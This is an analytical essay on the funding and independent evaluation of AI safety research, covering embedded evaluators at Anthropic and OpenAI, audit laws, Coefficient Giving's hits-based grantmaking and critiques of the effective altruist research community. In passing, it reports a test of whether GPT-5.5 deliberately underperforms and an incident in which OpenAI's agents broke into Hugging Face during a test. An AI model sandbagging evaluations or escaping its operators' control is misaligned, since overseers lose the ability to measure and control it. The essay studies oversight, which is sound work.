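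Anthropic gives evaluators three levels of access. At the lowest, where SecureBio is, evaluators carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. At the middle level, they receive more information and can publish without approval. METR, at the highest level, can also publish without approval, and Anthropic can insist only on cuts in narrow categories that it defined beforehand. Infobae's *Anthropic concede a una ONG acceso de empleado* (2026) explains that if METR considers a cut unjustified, it can say so in public without revealing what Anthropic removed. The possibility of a public objection gives Anthropic a reason to limit its cuts.

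Anthropic compares the arrangement to banking, where regulators place resident examiners inside the largest banks. The comparison supports having evaluators work on site, but a bank can't choose or dismiss its examiners. Anthropic could presumably end METR's stay, though doing so might hurt its reputation.

OpenAI's programme followed on 16 November, and *Our first phase of embedded assessments* named Apollo Research, METR, Transluce and Goodfire as participants. METR will look for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest run so far of reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from rewards. It sets its own priorities, but only within that run and the access OpenAI agrees to. Goodfire, which studies the inner workings of models, will report mainly to OpenAI's researchers. In *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026) thought this arrangement looked much like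 contract work. He welcomed the choice of organisations but concluded that the programme did not meet Altman's promise of employee-level access. Transluce also says that its own access falls short of that level.

Under Apollo's terms with OpenAI, OpenAI selects the employees Apollo's evaluators may speak to. If anyone else approaches them, the evaluators must tell OpenAI before having a substantive conversation. Apollo can't publish what it learns in conversation unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo can establish it independently. Apollo can tell readers when OpenAI declined to confirm something and explain how redactions affect its conclusions. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls Apollo's right to disclose these limits "meta-transparency" and treats it as essential to the pilot.

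Critics think the restrictions remove much of the value of being on site. Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety research group Nightingale, said in Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) that only two of the four organisations seemed able to talk to employees. None could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. She thinks talking to employees matters because they tell evaluators what the evaluators are missing. OpenAI replied that assessors can ask to speak to people who are not on the approved list, that no standards for this kind of work exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

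Employees may also hesitate to talk to outside evaluators. In October, OpenAI dismissed three employees for what it called violations of its rules on sensitive information. Two of them, Mikita Balesni and Tomek Korbak, said they believed they were dismissed for how they had communicated with outside evaluators, and Balesni wrote that former colleagues were now afraid to speak. OpenAI disputed this account. Whichever side is right, worried employees are less likely to tell an evaluator something useful, and an access agreement can't fully make up for that.

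### The White House accord and state audit laws

The voluntary White House Accord on Super Intelligence, which leading AI companies signed on 29 September, calls for each signatory to appoint and partner with an independent external auditor or evaluator. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that OpenAI presents its four assessors as part of meeting this commitment. The accord does not specify how much access the auditor gets or who pays, so a company could meet its wording while doing less than Altman earlier promised.

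State law could make outside scrutiny harder to avoid. Illinois's SB 315 provides for annual audits from 2028, and California's AB 1405 provides for a registry of AI auditors. A developer that must have an audit can't refuse to let outsiders in, but it can still choose the auditor unless the law gives that choice to someone else. A registry can narrow the choice, and how much that matters depends on who may register and whether auditors can be removed.

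Brundage and colleagues would go further than a list, with an accreditation programme for auditors and a nonprofit "auditor of auditors" modelled on the body that oversees the accountants of American public companies. Government would have the final say over the nonprofit's standards. A developer might still choose and pay its own auditor, but an auditor that was too lenient with a client could lose its accreditation, and with it the right to audit any developer.

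## The view that funders should choose people who share their concerns

Funders of AI safety research often lack solid evidence for judging a project, because researchers disagree about what would make advanced AI safe, and years may pass before anyone knows whether the project helped. Some funders therefore look for capable people who worry about the same risks as they do, and give them money and a good deal of freedom. Coefficient Giving, the source of more than half the philanthropic money listed for 2026, has publicly defended much of this approach for a decade.

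### Hits-based giving

Holden Karnofsky, who at the time approved grants together with Cari Tuna, explained the reasoning in a 2016 essay for Open Philanthropy, now Coefficient Giving. He called the approach "hits-based giving". It starts from expected value, the average of the possible results weighted by how likely each one is. Coefficient Giving's *Hits-Based Giving* still uses the example of a $1M grant that is certain to prevent 500 deaths, which is worth the same as a $1M grant with a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and a 90% chance of achieving nothing. A funder who accepts this can back many projects that fail if the occasional success is large enough.

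Karnofsky thought that a committee would rarely find such successes. He argued that a compromise among many people tends to be reasonable, but an exceptional idea usually depends on knowledge that is hard to pass on. He wanted the staff member who knew a subject best to decide, and to support strong leaders with few or no conditions. His ideal grantee had an unusual approach that few others appreciated. He could accept an idea that sounded strange to him at first, as long as the staff member had good answers to his questions. He admitted that working this way carried a real risk of overconfidence.

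Coefficient Giving now applies similar reasoning to founders of AI safety organisations. Its *About Project Tailwind* calls top talent "the bottleneck to progress" and asks for people who "care more about solving big problems than making big profits".

The full case for choosing people by shared concern combines four claims. A person's record predicts more than a proposal does, and a few projects produce most of the value. Researchers who don't share the concern drift to other questions once they have the money. Funders can decide quickly about people they or their contacts already trust.

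### People and proposals

Outside AI safety, the best evidence for backing people comes from biomedicine. *Incentives and Creativity* (Azoulay, Graff Zivin and Manso, 2011) compared scientists supported by the Howard Hughes Medical Institute, a large private funder, with similarly accomplished scientists who relied on the US National Institutes of Health.

Azoulay and colleagues begin with the geneticist Mario Capecchi, who asked the NIH in 1980 to fund three projects. The reviewers liked two of them and advised him to drop the third, a method for altering chosen genes in mammalian cells. He put almost all his effort into the third anyway, and in 2007 he shared a Nobel prize for the resulting work. If the project had failed, he would have lost his funding.

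HHMI tries to remove that danger by appointing scientists for about five years, usually renewing them at least once, and letting them change direction. The first review is lenient, and a scientist's achievements noticeably affect renewal only at the second. A standard NIH grant, by contrast, pays for a specified project, typically for three years, and is unlikely to be renewed if the project fails.

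Azoulay and colleagues compared 73 scientists whom HHMI appointed between 1993 and 1995 with 393 winners of prestigious early-career prizes. They gave more weight to the prize winners who most resembled the HHMI scientists, and measured how each group's output changed. They estimated that HHMI support raised the number of papers by 39% and nearly doubled the number among the most cited 1%. The HHMI scientists also published 35% more papers that did worse than anything they had written before their appointment. The increase in both hits and flops suggests that they were taking bigger risks, a pattern that would be harder to explain if HHMI had simply picked better scientists.

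HHMI did not assign its appointments at random, however, so its judges may have picked scientists who were about to try something new and would have done so with any funding. HHMI's scientists also had generous budgets and published no more papers per dollar than the NIH-funded scientists.

The study is also hard to use in defence of selection by shared concern, because it mainly compares two ways of treating good scientists after someone has picked them out. Expert juries had chosen the prize winners, too, for their promise rather than for a particular project. The study therefore supports long, forgiving grants better than it supports any way of choosing who gets them. The HHMI judges looked for independence, influential papers and the ability to run a laboratory. Azoulay and colleagues do not list agreement with HHMI about which diseases matter most among the criteria.

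Much of the benefit of patient funding would also come too late if transformative AI, meaning AI that changes society on the scale of an industrial revolution, arrives within the next few years. Coefficient Giving has a team planning for that possibility. For three years after the appointments, the two groups performed about equally, and the HHMI scientists pulled ahead only after four or five.

Other support for judging people is weaker. *Hits-Based Giving* says that past performance predicts future results and calls this one of Coefficient Giving's most consistent findings, but gives no figures. *The troubles with peer review for allocating research funding* points out that a funder who looks at records can support scientists who have unconventional ideas or are changing fields. That advantage is smaller in a young field, where many applicants have hardly any record. At MATS, applicants'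 files explained at most about a third of the variation in mentors' later ratings.

### A few large successes

*Hits-Based Giving* cites grants whose success made up for many failures, including the Rockefeller Foundation's funding of agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution, and Katharine McCormick's support for the contraceptive pill. Famous successes are a biased sample, since people forget the failures. Karnofsky conceded this in a footnote to the essay, though he thought a list of prominent philanthropists drawn up beforehand would have been fairly short. *How many hits does hits based giving get*, a proposal on the Effective Altruism Forum, called for a concrete study of how often the approach succeeds.

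Coefficient Giving's examples don't show how often its grants succeed. The three successes it describes in detail are protein design with AI, housing reform and campaigns against cages for hens. It also names disappointments, such as gene-drive research against malaria, which has advanced the science but has not yet saved lives. None of these is an AI safety project, and success in AI safety is especially hard to count because the main benefit would be a catastrophe that never happens.

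Even if a few projects produce most of the value, it doesn't follow that a few grantees should get most of the money. *Big Science vs. Little Science* examined how the impact of researchers' articles rises with funding. A researcher with twice the average grant could expect her best article to attract 58% more citations than that of one researcher with an average grant, but 14% fewer than the best article from a random pair of researchers with average grants. Results varied so much between people that funding a second researcher helped more than doubling the first one's grant, and two small grants yielded 20% more high-impact articles than one large grant.

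Citations are a crude measure of value, and some AI safety research needs a large team and expensive computing. A thousand grants of $160,000 would not buy the same research as Coefficient Giving's $160M for Resolution. Still, the rarity of success justifies very large grants only if the work needs that scale or the funder can tell in advance who will succeed. If nobody can tell, it is a reason to fund more people.

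Karnofsky's argument against committees has a similar limit. He preferred that individuals pursue the ideas that excite them, rather than everybody agreeing beforehand on what to pursue. That works well when many funders back different ideas. But when one organisation supplies over half the money, the individual judgement of its staff determines much more of what gets funded, and fewer other funders can support an idea the staff overlook.

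### Drift after the grant

Coefficient Giving's advice to founders comes close to making the argument from drift. Its *Frequently Asked Questions* warns that a nonprofit cannot point to rising revenue as evidence that its work is succeeding, and that even a company's revenue may not track its effect on AI risk. Founders therefore have to keep choosing what matters with little feedback.

Suppose a funder pays a machine-learning professor to find out whether a model can hide its abilities from testers. Progress is slow. One of her students notices that it is easier to get clear, publishable results on a related question, why models give different answers to reworded exam questions. The student needs papers to get a job, so the lab does a little more of this work each year. After three years, the lab may be doing excellent research that somebody else would gladly have funded, but it has made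 little progress on the original question. The funder has trouble objecting because the lab is productive and the two questions look similar to an outsider. A professor who feared that deceptive models would cause a catastrophe would have her own reason to return to the harder question.

This is plausible, and the HHMI study gives it some indirect support. After their appointment, HHMI's scientists changed topics more than the comparison group did, with about 10% less overlap between the subject keywords of their old and new papers. HHMI wanted this, but a funder with a narrower purpose has to care what researchers study when they are free to change topics. The study does not show that researchers who share a funder's concern stay closer to its purpose. Testing that would mean giving similar grants to researchers with and without the concern, then comparing what they study several years later.

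Funders can also limit drift by defining the project tightly, paying in stages or refusing to renew. Each of these takes away some of the freedom that hits-based giving is meant to protect, so choosing people who share the funder's concerns is attractive mainly as a substitute for supervision.

A founder's stated concern about AI safety is not a reliable guide to what an organisation will do later. OpenAI professed concern about the dangers of AI from its early years, and Coefficient Giving once gave it a grant. One commenter on *AI safety is extremely bottlenecked on grantmakers*, a May 2026 recruiting post by a manager at Coefficient Giving, called that grant "fairly terrible" in hindsight, though others may judge it more kindly.

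Concern is also hard to observe, because applicants who know what a funder wants to hear can say it. A funder may therefore look for years of relevant work instead. MATS's *Coefficient Giving — Technical AI Safety*, a listing for fellows who want to work with Coefficient Giving's technical team, lists earlier AI safety mentorship programmes and jobs as useful background, though slightly less so for generalists. Such a history is good evidence of commitment and knowledge, but it is easiest to acquire for people who have already been accepted into the field.

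### How fast trust works

Trust speeds up decisions. Coefficient Giving lets experienced staff approve some grants on short timelines, and one went from proposal to approval in three days. For Project Tailwind, it pays a bounty for successful referrals and employs talent scouts. Coefficient Giving's *We want the world's top talent at the helm* predicts that many of the most promising leads will come from referrals, scouts and staff's own networking. People who use the public form may not get a reply.

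According to the recruiting post, identifying a gap in the field and persuading a founder to fill it takes far more staff time per dollar than handling applications or renewals. The team had closed an open call to make room for this work. Its manager defended the decision by saying that important gaps had attracted no good applications, which is a fair reason to go looking. But according to the same post, when the team hires one grantmaker too few, millions of dollars usually sit unspent for another year. A commenter who had sometimes evaluated grants for the Survival and Flourishing Fund wondered why its temporary evaluators could distribute millions within a month or two while Coefficient Giving was short of staff. The manager replied that those evaluators respond to applications, whereas much of his team's effort goes into creating new projects.

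Networks therefore save time when the best candidate is already in them. When she isn't, an open call may reach her sooner.

### What the survey can show

Coefficient Giving's main evidence about people is a survey it ran in 2020 and again in 2023, among people who were working on catastrophic risks or seemed likely to. Over 60% of respondents credited a specific fieldbuilding project. In 2023 it asked 329 respondents to list their four greatest influences without prompting. University groups came up most often, at 25%, followed by 80,000 Hours at 20%.

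These answers are good evidence that courses, groups and advice affect careers. The percentages are less reliable, because Coefficient Giving found some respondents through the organisations whose influence it wanted to measure, and people may have been inclined to mention projects they knew it funded.

More seriously, a survey of people in the field leaves out those who never joined. Suppose a university group meets 100 students, and ten of them enter AI safety. A survey of those ten might find that six credit the group, and it would find the same even if the group had put off thirty of the other students by treating their doubts as ignorance. Aaron Gertler of 80,000 Hours acknowledges that people who don't get involved are hard to survey, but thinks a single bad impression rarely drives anyone away for good. He may be right, but surveying only people who joined can't confirm it.

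The six also can't be sure what they would have done without the group. A better test would compare the later work of everyone who applied to a programme, including those it narrowly rejected. That would measure the effect of the programme, but to defend selection by concern, a funder would also have to show that people who shared its concern did better research than equally able people who didn't.

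### Agreement about the risk and agreement about the remedy

Two researchers can both believe that advanced AI might cause a catastrophe but agree on little else. One expects models to learn deception during training and wants to study their internal workings. The other expects governments to race each other into deploying unsafe systems and wants to work on treaties. A funder can support both if it asks only for concern about catastrophe. If it also asks for agreement about the cause, it will exclude one of them and lose a chance to find out that its own account is wrong.

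The drift argument supports the broader test, because either researcher has a reason to stay with the problem when easier work is available. Hits-based giving even counts against the narrower test, since Karnofsky hoped to fund approaches that would sound strange to him. Project Tailwind's published rules are consistent with the broader test. Its system automatically rejects proposals with no direct connection to catastrophic risks from AI, but Coefficient Giving invites founders to bring ideas that are not on its list and expects the best founders to have strong opinions of their own. It is harder to predict from the rules whether staff will fund founders who think Coefficient Giving has misunderstood the problem.

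Funders do not always require applicants to share their concerns. Coefficient Giving's *Navigators Incubator* seeks people to protect AI systems from theft and tampering, because most people who work on catastrophic AI risk lack the necessary security experience. Applicants need a strong background in security or something similar, but having thought deeply about existential risk is only "nice to have". Participants get six months to two years to study a problem and develop a plan, and they are not guaranteed a grant afterwards. This lets Coefficient Giving see what they choose to work on before it commits larger sums, which checks for drift more directly than asking about their beliefs at the start.

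Supporters of choosing through trusted networks can also reply that small open grants keep the field accessible. Manifund lets individual grantmakers, called regrantors, decide independently and can pay within days, and BlueDot Impact makes fast grants to newcomers. These grants reduce the risk of missing someone, and they cost little. BlueDot's Rapid Grants have together cost less than 3% of the grant to Resolution. An outsider with an odd idea can use a small grant to run an experiment and begin to build the record that larger funders want to see.

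But a typical Rapid Grant pays for computing time, not a colleague's salary. A researcher whose experiment works will soon need a funder who can pay salaries, and organisations that find their own grantees hold most of that money. Small grants would be a stronger answer if funders reserved some larger grants for people who had good early results but explained the danger differently from the funder.

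## The view that one community sets the questions

Coefficient Giving defends its reliance on trusted people as a quick way to find talent. Several researchers who study the field from outside describe a community that recruits, trains and funds its own members, and so largely decides which of AI's dangers count as AI safety.

Effective altruism and longtermism unite this community. Effective altruism is a movement whose members try to do as much good as they can with their money and careers. Its organisations typically rank causes by importance, tractability (whether more effort would help) and neglectedness (how few others are working on them), according to *Effective altruism, technoscience and the making of philanthropic value* (Taillandier, Stephens and Vanderslott, 2025). Longtermism is the view that the welfare of future generations should count for much more in decisions than it does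 now. A longtermist may prioritise AI risk over malaria because a catastrophe that ended humanity would also prevent all future lives.

### Forums, forecasts, papers and prizes

Shazeda Ahmed, then at Princeton, and four colleagues made the sociological case for this view in *Field-building and the Epistemic Culture of AI Safety* (First Monday, 2024). They argue that overlapping groups interested in effective altruism, longtermism and existential risk (threats to humanity's survival) have merged into one "epistemic community", a group with shared values and ways of producing knowledge. Its epistemic culture is the practices by which members come to accept something as known, such as where they publish, whose judgement they trust and what they treat as evidence.

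The paper opens with an imagined computer science student. She joins a campus group that reads *Superintelligence*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom's 2014 book on the dangers of very capable AI, and follows debates about the future on online forums. She decides to work on AI risk and takes a job building language models at a tech company. In her spare time she reads safety papers posted on those forums. Eventually she notices that the community that shaped her choices is also influencing how companies, journalists and politicians think about AI.

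Ahmed and her colleagues studied four of the community's activities and say each strengthens the others. Web forums and careers advice bring people in and direct them to jobs. The 80,000 Hours job board, for example, has listed openings at OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and the UK government. Forecasts of when powerful AI will arrive make the work seem urgent, which affects the careers people choose and the problems they tackle first. Safety research gives forecasters new results to reason from. Researchers can post it on the forums without waiting for peer review, so others build on it quickly. Prize competitions pay people, including newcomers, to think about problems a sponsor has picked.

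The Future Fund (2022), the grantmaking body of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, ran one such competition. It offered $15,000 to $1.5M for analysis that changed its basic assumptions about AI. The large prizes were for shifting its estimates of when advanced AI would arrive, or of how likely AI was to escape human control or concentrate power. Few funders pay people to prove them wrong, so the competition is some evidence that the fund was open to changing its mind. But the fund still chose which of its beliefs the large prizes covered.

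In *Episode 101* of the philosophy podcast Overthink, Ahmed said that her team began looking for people who do AI safety work in 2022 by examining the Future Fund, which dissolved after FTX went bankrupt. The fund was a sensible place to find the community, but a sample that starts from an effective altruist fund will contain a lot of effective altruists, so it can't show what share of AI safety research they do. The team also described this community in detail and mostly left out parallel ones, such as researchers on algorithmic bias. The study is therefore better evidence of how members of the community influence each other than of what happens to people outside it.

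*Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) draws a practical lesson from this view. It treats the community's heavy reliance on trust and reputation as a warning of "monoculture", and proposes that researchers publish their materials and document their tests so that a stranger can check a claim without knowing who made it.

### Which dangers count

The philosopher Seth Lazar and Alondra Nelson, a former acting director of the White House science office, criticised the field's choice of questions. They argued in *AI safety on whose terms?* (2023), a short article in *Science*, that the field's prevailing technical agenda was inadequate and that only a "sociotechnical" approach could limit the dangers of advanced AI. Lazar uses "sociotechnical" to describe work that treats an AI system as part of larger social systems.

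Suppose a police force uses face recognition and arrests the wrong man. A purely technical researcher would try to lower the error rate. A sociotechnical researcher would also ask whether officers treat a match as proof, who decided to buy the system and how the man can challenge his arrest. The same approach applies to a model that might escape its operators' control, since much depends on who is watching it and what they are paid to notice. Lazar and Nelson also pointed out that AI companies were reportedly funding safety research while cutting the "trust and safety" teams that dealt with harm from existing products.

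Timnit Gebru and Émile Torres, also writing in First Monday in 2024, criticised the field's intellectual origins. According to *Whose Safety?* (2026), which adopts their thesis, they connect leading AI safety thinkers and organisations to seven overlapping ideologies, abbreviated as TESCREAL: transhumanism (the hope of using technology to enhance human beings), Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism, Rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Gebru and Torres argue that these ideologies descend from a second wave of eugenics. *Whose Safety?* then asks whom a field with those roots intends to save.

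Part of this dispute is about what "AI safety" means. Harding and Kirk-Giannini (2025), in *What Is AI Safety?*, prefer a broad definition that covers any project that aims to prevent or reduce harm from AI. They contrast it with a definition that limits the field exclusively or mainly to catastrophes caused by future systems, and so treats bias and privacy as peripheral. Mike Solana, a vice president at the investment firm Founders Fund, told Semafor that widening the term was a "purposeful confusion" of threats to civilisation with complaints about the pictures a model generates (*The risks of expanding the definition of ‘AI safety’*).

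Solana is right that the two kinds of harm differ in scale, and a funder may reasonably specialise in one. But a wrongful arrest is still a safety matter for the person arrested, as *Views on AI aren't binary* (2023) says in almost those words. The definition matters most when it determines funding. If a government announces a budget for "AI safety" and its advisers all use the narrow meaning, research on wrongful arrests is excluded before anyone has compared its merits with those of other research.

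### Alike, like-minded or closed

Critics of the community often treat three claims as one: that its members are alike, that they prefer certain questions, and that they keep other people's questions out. Any of these could be true without the others.

To show that members are alike, a critic would have to compare AI safety researchers with the people who might otherwise do the work, such as other machine-learning researchers. The figures usually quoted come from a 2019 survey of effective altruists. Taillandier and colleagues report that most respondents were white, male and between 25 and 34, over 90% had a higher-education degree, and 46% were vegan. But many effective altruists work on poverty or animal welfare, and young male graduates are common in computer science. Members' reading may be more relevant to their research than their age or diet. Ahmed described a shared canon of *Superintelligence*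 and a few books by the philosophers William MacAskill and Toby Ord. But she also found that some of her interviewees neither called themselves effective altruists nor believed in longtermism. She had met people who wore the movement's merchandise but said they just liked the community.

The preference for certain questions is better documented. *What Is AI Safety?* shows that researchers and even reference works often define the field in terms of catastrophic risk. Funders have leaned the same way for a decade. In 2016, Holden Karnofsky explained why Open Philanthropy had made AI a priority. He wrote that no field, academic or otherwise, had established expertise on the risks of advanced AI, and that he knew of nobody who had clearly thought harder about them than Bostrom or the staff of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit founded to prepare for superhuman AI. He may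 well have been right, but this also meant that the funder would build up a new group of experts, starting with people who already shared its worry.

It is normal for a research community to prefer some questions, and cancer researchers are not faulted for not studying heart disease. The preference has wider effects here because Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, supplies over half the listed philanthropic money. Measuring the preference properly would require letting similar researchers inside and outside the community choose their own questions, then comparing their choices. Counts of papers, citations and topics are a rougher measure.

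Exclusion is the most serious charge and the hardest to prove, because the evidence would have to include rejected proposals and, ideally, ideas that people didn't think were worth proposing. A good test would be to send grant evaluators pairs of equally strong proposals that differ in the question asked or in whether the applicant knows anyone in the field.

Most of the existing evidence concerns rules and habits. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* describes the Alignment Forum, a selective offshoot of the discussion site LessWrong. Would-be members must first earn "significant trust" from existing ones, and working on alignment for a living isn't enough. The same article quotes Alex Altair, an independent researcher who, when choosing people for a new team, found it far easier to take on someone he knew than to vet "a random person from the internet". A workshop report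 from Stanford Ethics in Society notes that community advocacy groups are missing from much AI safety work, though their absence doesn't show that anyone turned them away. Coefficient Giving is the main funder of Transformer, which published a long criticism of the field's insularity and of its funders' close ties to researchers. This suggests that the community isn't fully closed.

Academics did some of the excluding too. David Krueger, an AI professor in Montreal, told Transformer that until quite recently most academics dismissed alignment research as "very fringe". A computer science professor told Taillandier and colleagues that if he spent more time on AI safety, he would lose his funding and could support fewer students. Some of the field's separate institutions exist because universities weren't interested. Krueger has also criticised the habits that developed in those institutions.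 When he asked safety researchers outside universities why they didn't publish in the usual venues, one answer was that everyone they wanted to talk to already worked with them.

### How a field can keep people out without trying

A field can discourage outsiders even if nobody in it wants to. The best evidence for this comes from biomedicine. In *Does Science Advance One Funeral at a Time?*, Azoulay, Fons-Rosen and Graff Zivin (2019) started with 12,935 elite life scientists, identified by their funding, citations, patents, prizes or membership of national academies. Of these, 452 died between 1975 and 2003 while still active in research, at an average age of 61. Azoulay and colleagues used software that groups articles by content to map the subfields in which each of these 452 scientists had recently published. They then compared the development of those subfields with that of similar subfields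 whose elite scientists had lived.

After a star scientist died, their collaborators published much less in the subfield, while everyone else published more, by an average of 8.6% in the working paper. The additional articles were disproportionately likely to become highly cited. The subfields as a whole grew by about 7%, according to the American Economic Association's summary, *Scientific progress one funeral at a time* (2019). The new contributors came mainly from other fields and built on a different body of earlier research; rivals within the subfield did not take over.

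Azoulay and colleagues found little sign that stars had used their influence over grants or journals to block anyone. The prospect of challenging a luminary seems to have deterred outsiders. People in such a field have largely agreed on which questions matter and how to study them, and a newcomer with another approach can guess that it will be poorly received. After a star died, fewer outsiders entered subfields where the star's close collaborators still had power over funding or publication. There was suggestive evidence of the same in tight-knit subfields and those built around a narrow set of ideas.

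In AI safety, the equivalent might be a sociologist who studies how hospital staff come to defer to software. Her work bears on whether people will notice when a capable model misleads them. She reads funders' calls for proposals, sees that past grantees have a vocabulary and a reading list she doesn't share, and applies to a medical charity instead. No evaluator has rejected her, so a study of rejection rates would not detect the problem.

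But the 7% may not carry over to AI safety. Azoulay and colleagues warn against applying their findings to fields with a different structure. Biomedical researchers work in thousands of small, partly independent subfields, and the death of one scientist disturbs only a few of them. AI safety is much smaller, and its funders would keep their preferences if any one researcher disappeared. The outsiders in the study were themselves life scientists, who could fund their new work with grants from the usual agencies. Someone who thinks AI safety funders have the wrong priorities may have no comparable source of money.

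AI safety is also growing fast, and MATS alone had about 2,200 applicants for its summer 2026 round, so newcomers in general are evidently not scared off by the field. But most of those applicants presumably shared the field's concerns already, since MATS asks for that, and their number is therefore little evidence about people like the sociologist.

### A warning from a member

An essay posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in 2026 makes a similar argument about money, from inside the community. Effective altruists identified AI as a top cause, and some of them joined AI companies to make the technology safer. A few of those companies, above all Anthropic, became very valuable. Their staff are now rich, and many will give through charities and advisers that the movement set up, with some of the money going to organisations that evaluate the donors' employers.

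The author doesn't think anybody planned this or that the donors are insincere. The donors have similar friends, information and financial interests, so they will tend to like the same projects. Work that helps Anthropic operate more safely will appeal to them more than work implying that Anthropic should stop. A commenter added that the selection starts earlier, with who chooses to work at Anthropic.

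The essay makes predictions, which is unusual in this debate. It predicts that within five years, more than 40% of the money for AI safety nonprofits will come from Anthropic shares, and funding for groups that call for binding limits on AI development will grow more slowly than funding for other groups. The author will concede if most of the money comes from outside the industry and research findings have led to binding constraints on Anthropic.

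It is too early to judge these predictions. In 2026 Coefficient Giving's money still came mainly from Tuna and Moskovitz, not from Anthropic's staff. The author also expected METR, as an independent evaluator, to grow more slowly than evaluators closer to Anthropic unless it found substantial money outside the industry. METR secured $71M in commitments within six months, which shows that an independent evaluator can raise a great deal, but that figure alone doesn't show which evaluators are growing faster.

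### Disagreements among members

Defenders of the community reply, correctly, that its members argue constantly. Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety, called the enthusiasm for mechanistic interpretability "misguided" and blamed it partly on the views of Anthropic's leaders and associated grantmakers. Peter Singer, whose philosophy inspired much of effective altruism, had reservations about putting existential risk ahead of poverty. A researcher at Open Philanthropy told Taillandier and colleagues that the movement's leaders had moved towards existential risk and seemed out of touch with other members. Ahmed also found the community divided over regulation.

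This disagreement is good evidence against the claim that members all think the same, but weaker evidence against the claim that they prefer certain questions. People can argue about whether interpretability will prevent a catastrophe without any of them asking how a wrongly arrested man gets his case reviewed. The dispute over whether to halt AI development goes deeper, since it affects what research is for. But Ahmed remarked that the people who wanted to stop were not particularly well funded, so the range of opinion on a forum can be much wider than the range of funded projects.

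*A World in which AI Evaluates AI*, a sociology paper from August 2026, describes AI safety as a space between fields, in which individual researchers with mixed credentials connect universities to companies. If so, calling the field one community is too simple. But a map of who works with whom can't show whether these researchers bring in new questions or only carry the same ones to more places.

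### Governments and universities

Interest in these risks also extends well beyond effective altruism. Governments help fund research on them through AI Forge and the Alignment Project. Naomi Saphra, an interpretability researcher at Harvard, told Transformer that safety had become a "super, super hot topic" in academia. She said that until recently, academics had been as suspicious of the field as they would be of somebody "trying to recruit you to their religion".

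Ahmed and her colleagues would not be surprised by this, because they argue that the community's members have spread through industry, universities and policy organisations and so keep influencing debate there. Paul Christiano, for example, founded the research group from which METR grew and became head of safety at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation. When an official with that background funds the same research as Coefficient Giving, it isn't clear whether the official reached that judgement independently or brought it from the community.

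Independent evidence helps to tell these apart. Ahmed called the community's subject "speculative" on the podcast, which fairly described much of it when she and her colleagues began their study. Since then, OpenAI's agents have broken into Hugging Face during a test. A security official who has never heard of longtermism now has a professional reason to study how AI agents escape their operators' control. The incident is much weaker evidence for the community's views about human extinction, or for ranking that danger above every other.

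### Where an idea comes from

The reply to Gebru and Torres is that an idea's origin doesn't show whether it is true. This is correct but incomplete. A critic of transhumanism with the same access could repeat Apollo Research's test of whether GPT-5.5 underperforms on purpose, and get the same answer. People can also worry about a catastrophe without being longtermists, because it would kill people who are alive today.

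A field's origins are more relevant to which questions it studies than to whether its results are sound. Even if all its experiments were sound, its founders' interests could explain why nobody had run certain others. The history Gebru and Torres give might help explain such a gap, but a critic would still have to name the missing research and show that it was worth doing.

Researchers' backgrounds also matter when nobody can test their claims. An estimate of the chance that AI will wipe out humanity this century rests largely on the judgement of whoever makes it. If ten forecasters have read the same books, trust the same colleagues and learned to reason about AI on the same forums, their agreement is much weaker evidence than agreement among ten people who reached the number independently.

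## The view that AI companies steer research through jobs, money and access

The companies that build AI have more at stake in safety research than effective altruists do. A single finding can delay a product, strengthen the case for a new law or reassure a big customer. Companies also help decide who gets a job, a grant, computing power or access to an unreleased model, and they have a strong incentive to favor researchers whose questions and methods suit them. That is a reason to worry about their influence even if no researcher fakes results.

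### Jobs

Between a quarter and a half of earlier fellows in Anthropic's fellowship reportedly received full-time offers. A fellow who hopes for an offer has a reason to pick a project that Anthropic will find useful, even if nobody suggests it. To find out how often fellows do this, someone would have to compare their projects with those of equally able researchers who don't want a company job.

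Hiring can also spread a researcher's methods without the company changing her mind about anything. A company that likes her work can pay her to continue it and give her colleagues and computing power, so that she publishes more than she would have elsewhere. If she then becomes a mentor at MATS, as staff of Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI have done, newcomers learn her methods.

People also move between funders and company-linked foundations. Michael Belinsky, who led Schmidt Sciences' AI safety programme, left for the OpenAI Foundation in July 2026, according to Manifund. This move alone is not evidence of bias, but grantmakers who might want a job at one of these foundations have a mild reason to stay on good terms with AI companies.

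### Grants

OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft and Amazon Web Services support the Alignment Project, the pooled fund run by the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). OpenAI gave £5.6M of the fund's £27M, according to AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*. That is about a fifth of the total and nearly half of the £12M that new backers added in February 2026.

According to Business Today's *OpenAI commits $7.5 million to independent AI alignment research fund*, OpenAI says its money does not influence which projects the fund selects. This is easy to believe for the first round, because most of the choosing must have happened before OpenAI joined. AISI had received more than 800 applications, shortlisted 101 and sent the full proposals to expert reviewers and a moderation board. It announced the 60 winners on the same day as OpenAI's contribution. Anthropic and AWS had backed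 the fund since its launch in July 2025.

Companies have some connection to the fund's advisers, who guide its research focus. One of the seven, Zico Kolter, sat on OpenAI's board when the fund launched, according to Transformer's *UK launches £15 million AI alignment project*. The fund's website lists him only as a professor at Carnegie Mellon University. Another adviser is a visiting scientist at Google DeepMind. But the seven also include Yoshua Bengio, whose nonprofit LawZero won one of the first grants. LawZero is designing an AI system whose checking component has as little capacity as possible to pursue its own goals. The leading companies are selling agents, which act on their own over many steps, so they would be unlikely to choose this project if they wanted only to support their existing products.

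The fund's purpose limits what it supports more than its advisers do. It pays for alignment research, so a researcher who wants to study how governments could enforce a halt to AI development would have to apply elsewhere. A company can therefore back the whole fund, leave every decision to AISI and still be confident that the money won't go to a campaign to shut the company down.

AISI also depends on some of the fund's backers for access to the models it tests. A company unhappy with a test result could decline to contribute to the next round. This would hurt grant applicants, not AISI's own testers, but AISI's managers would presumably still prefer to avoid it.

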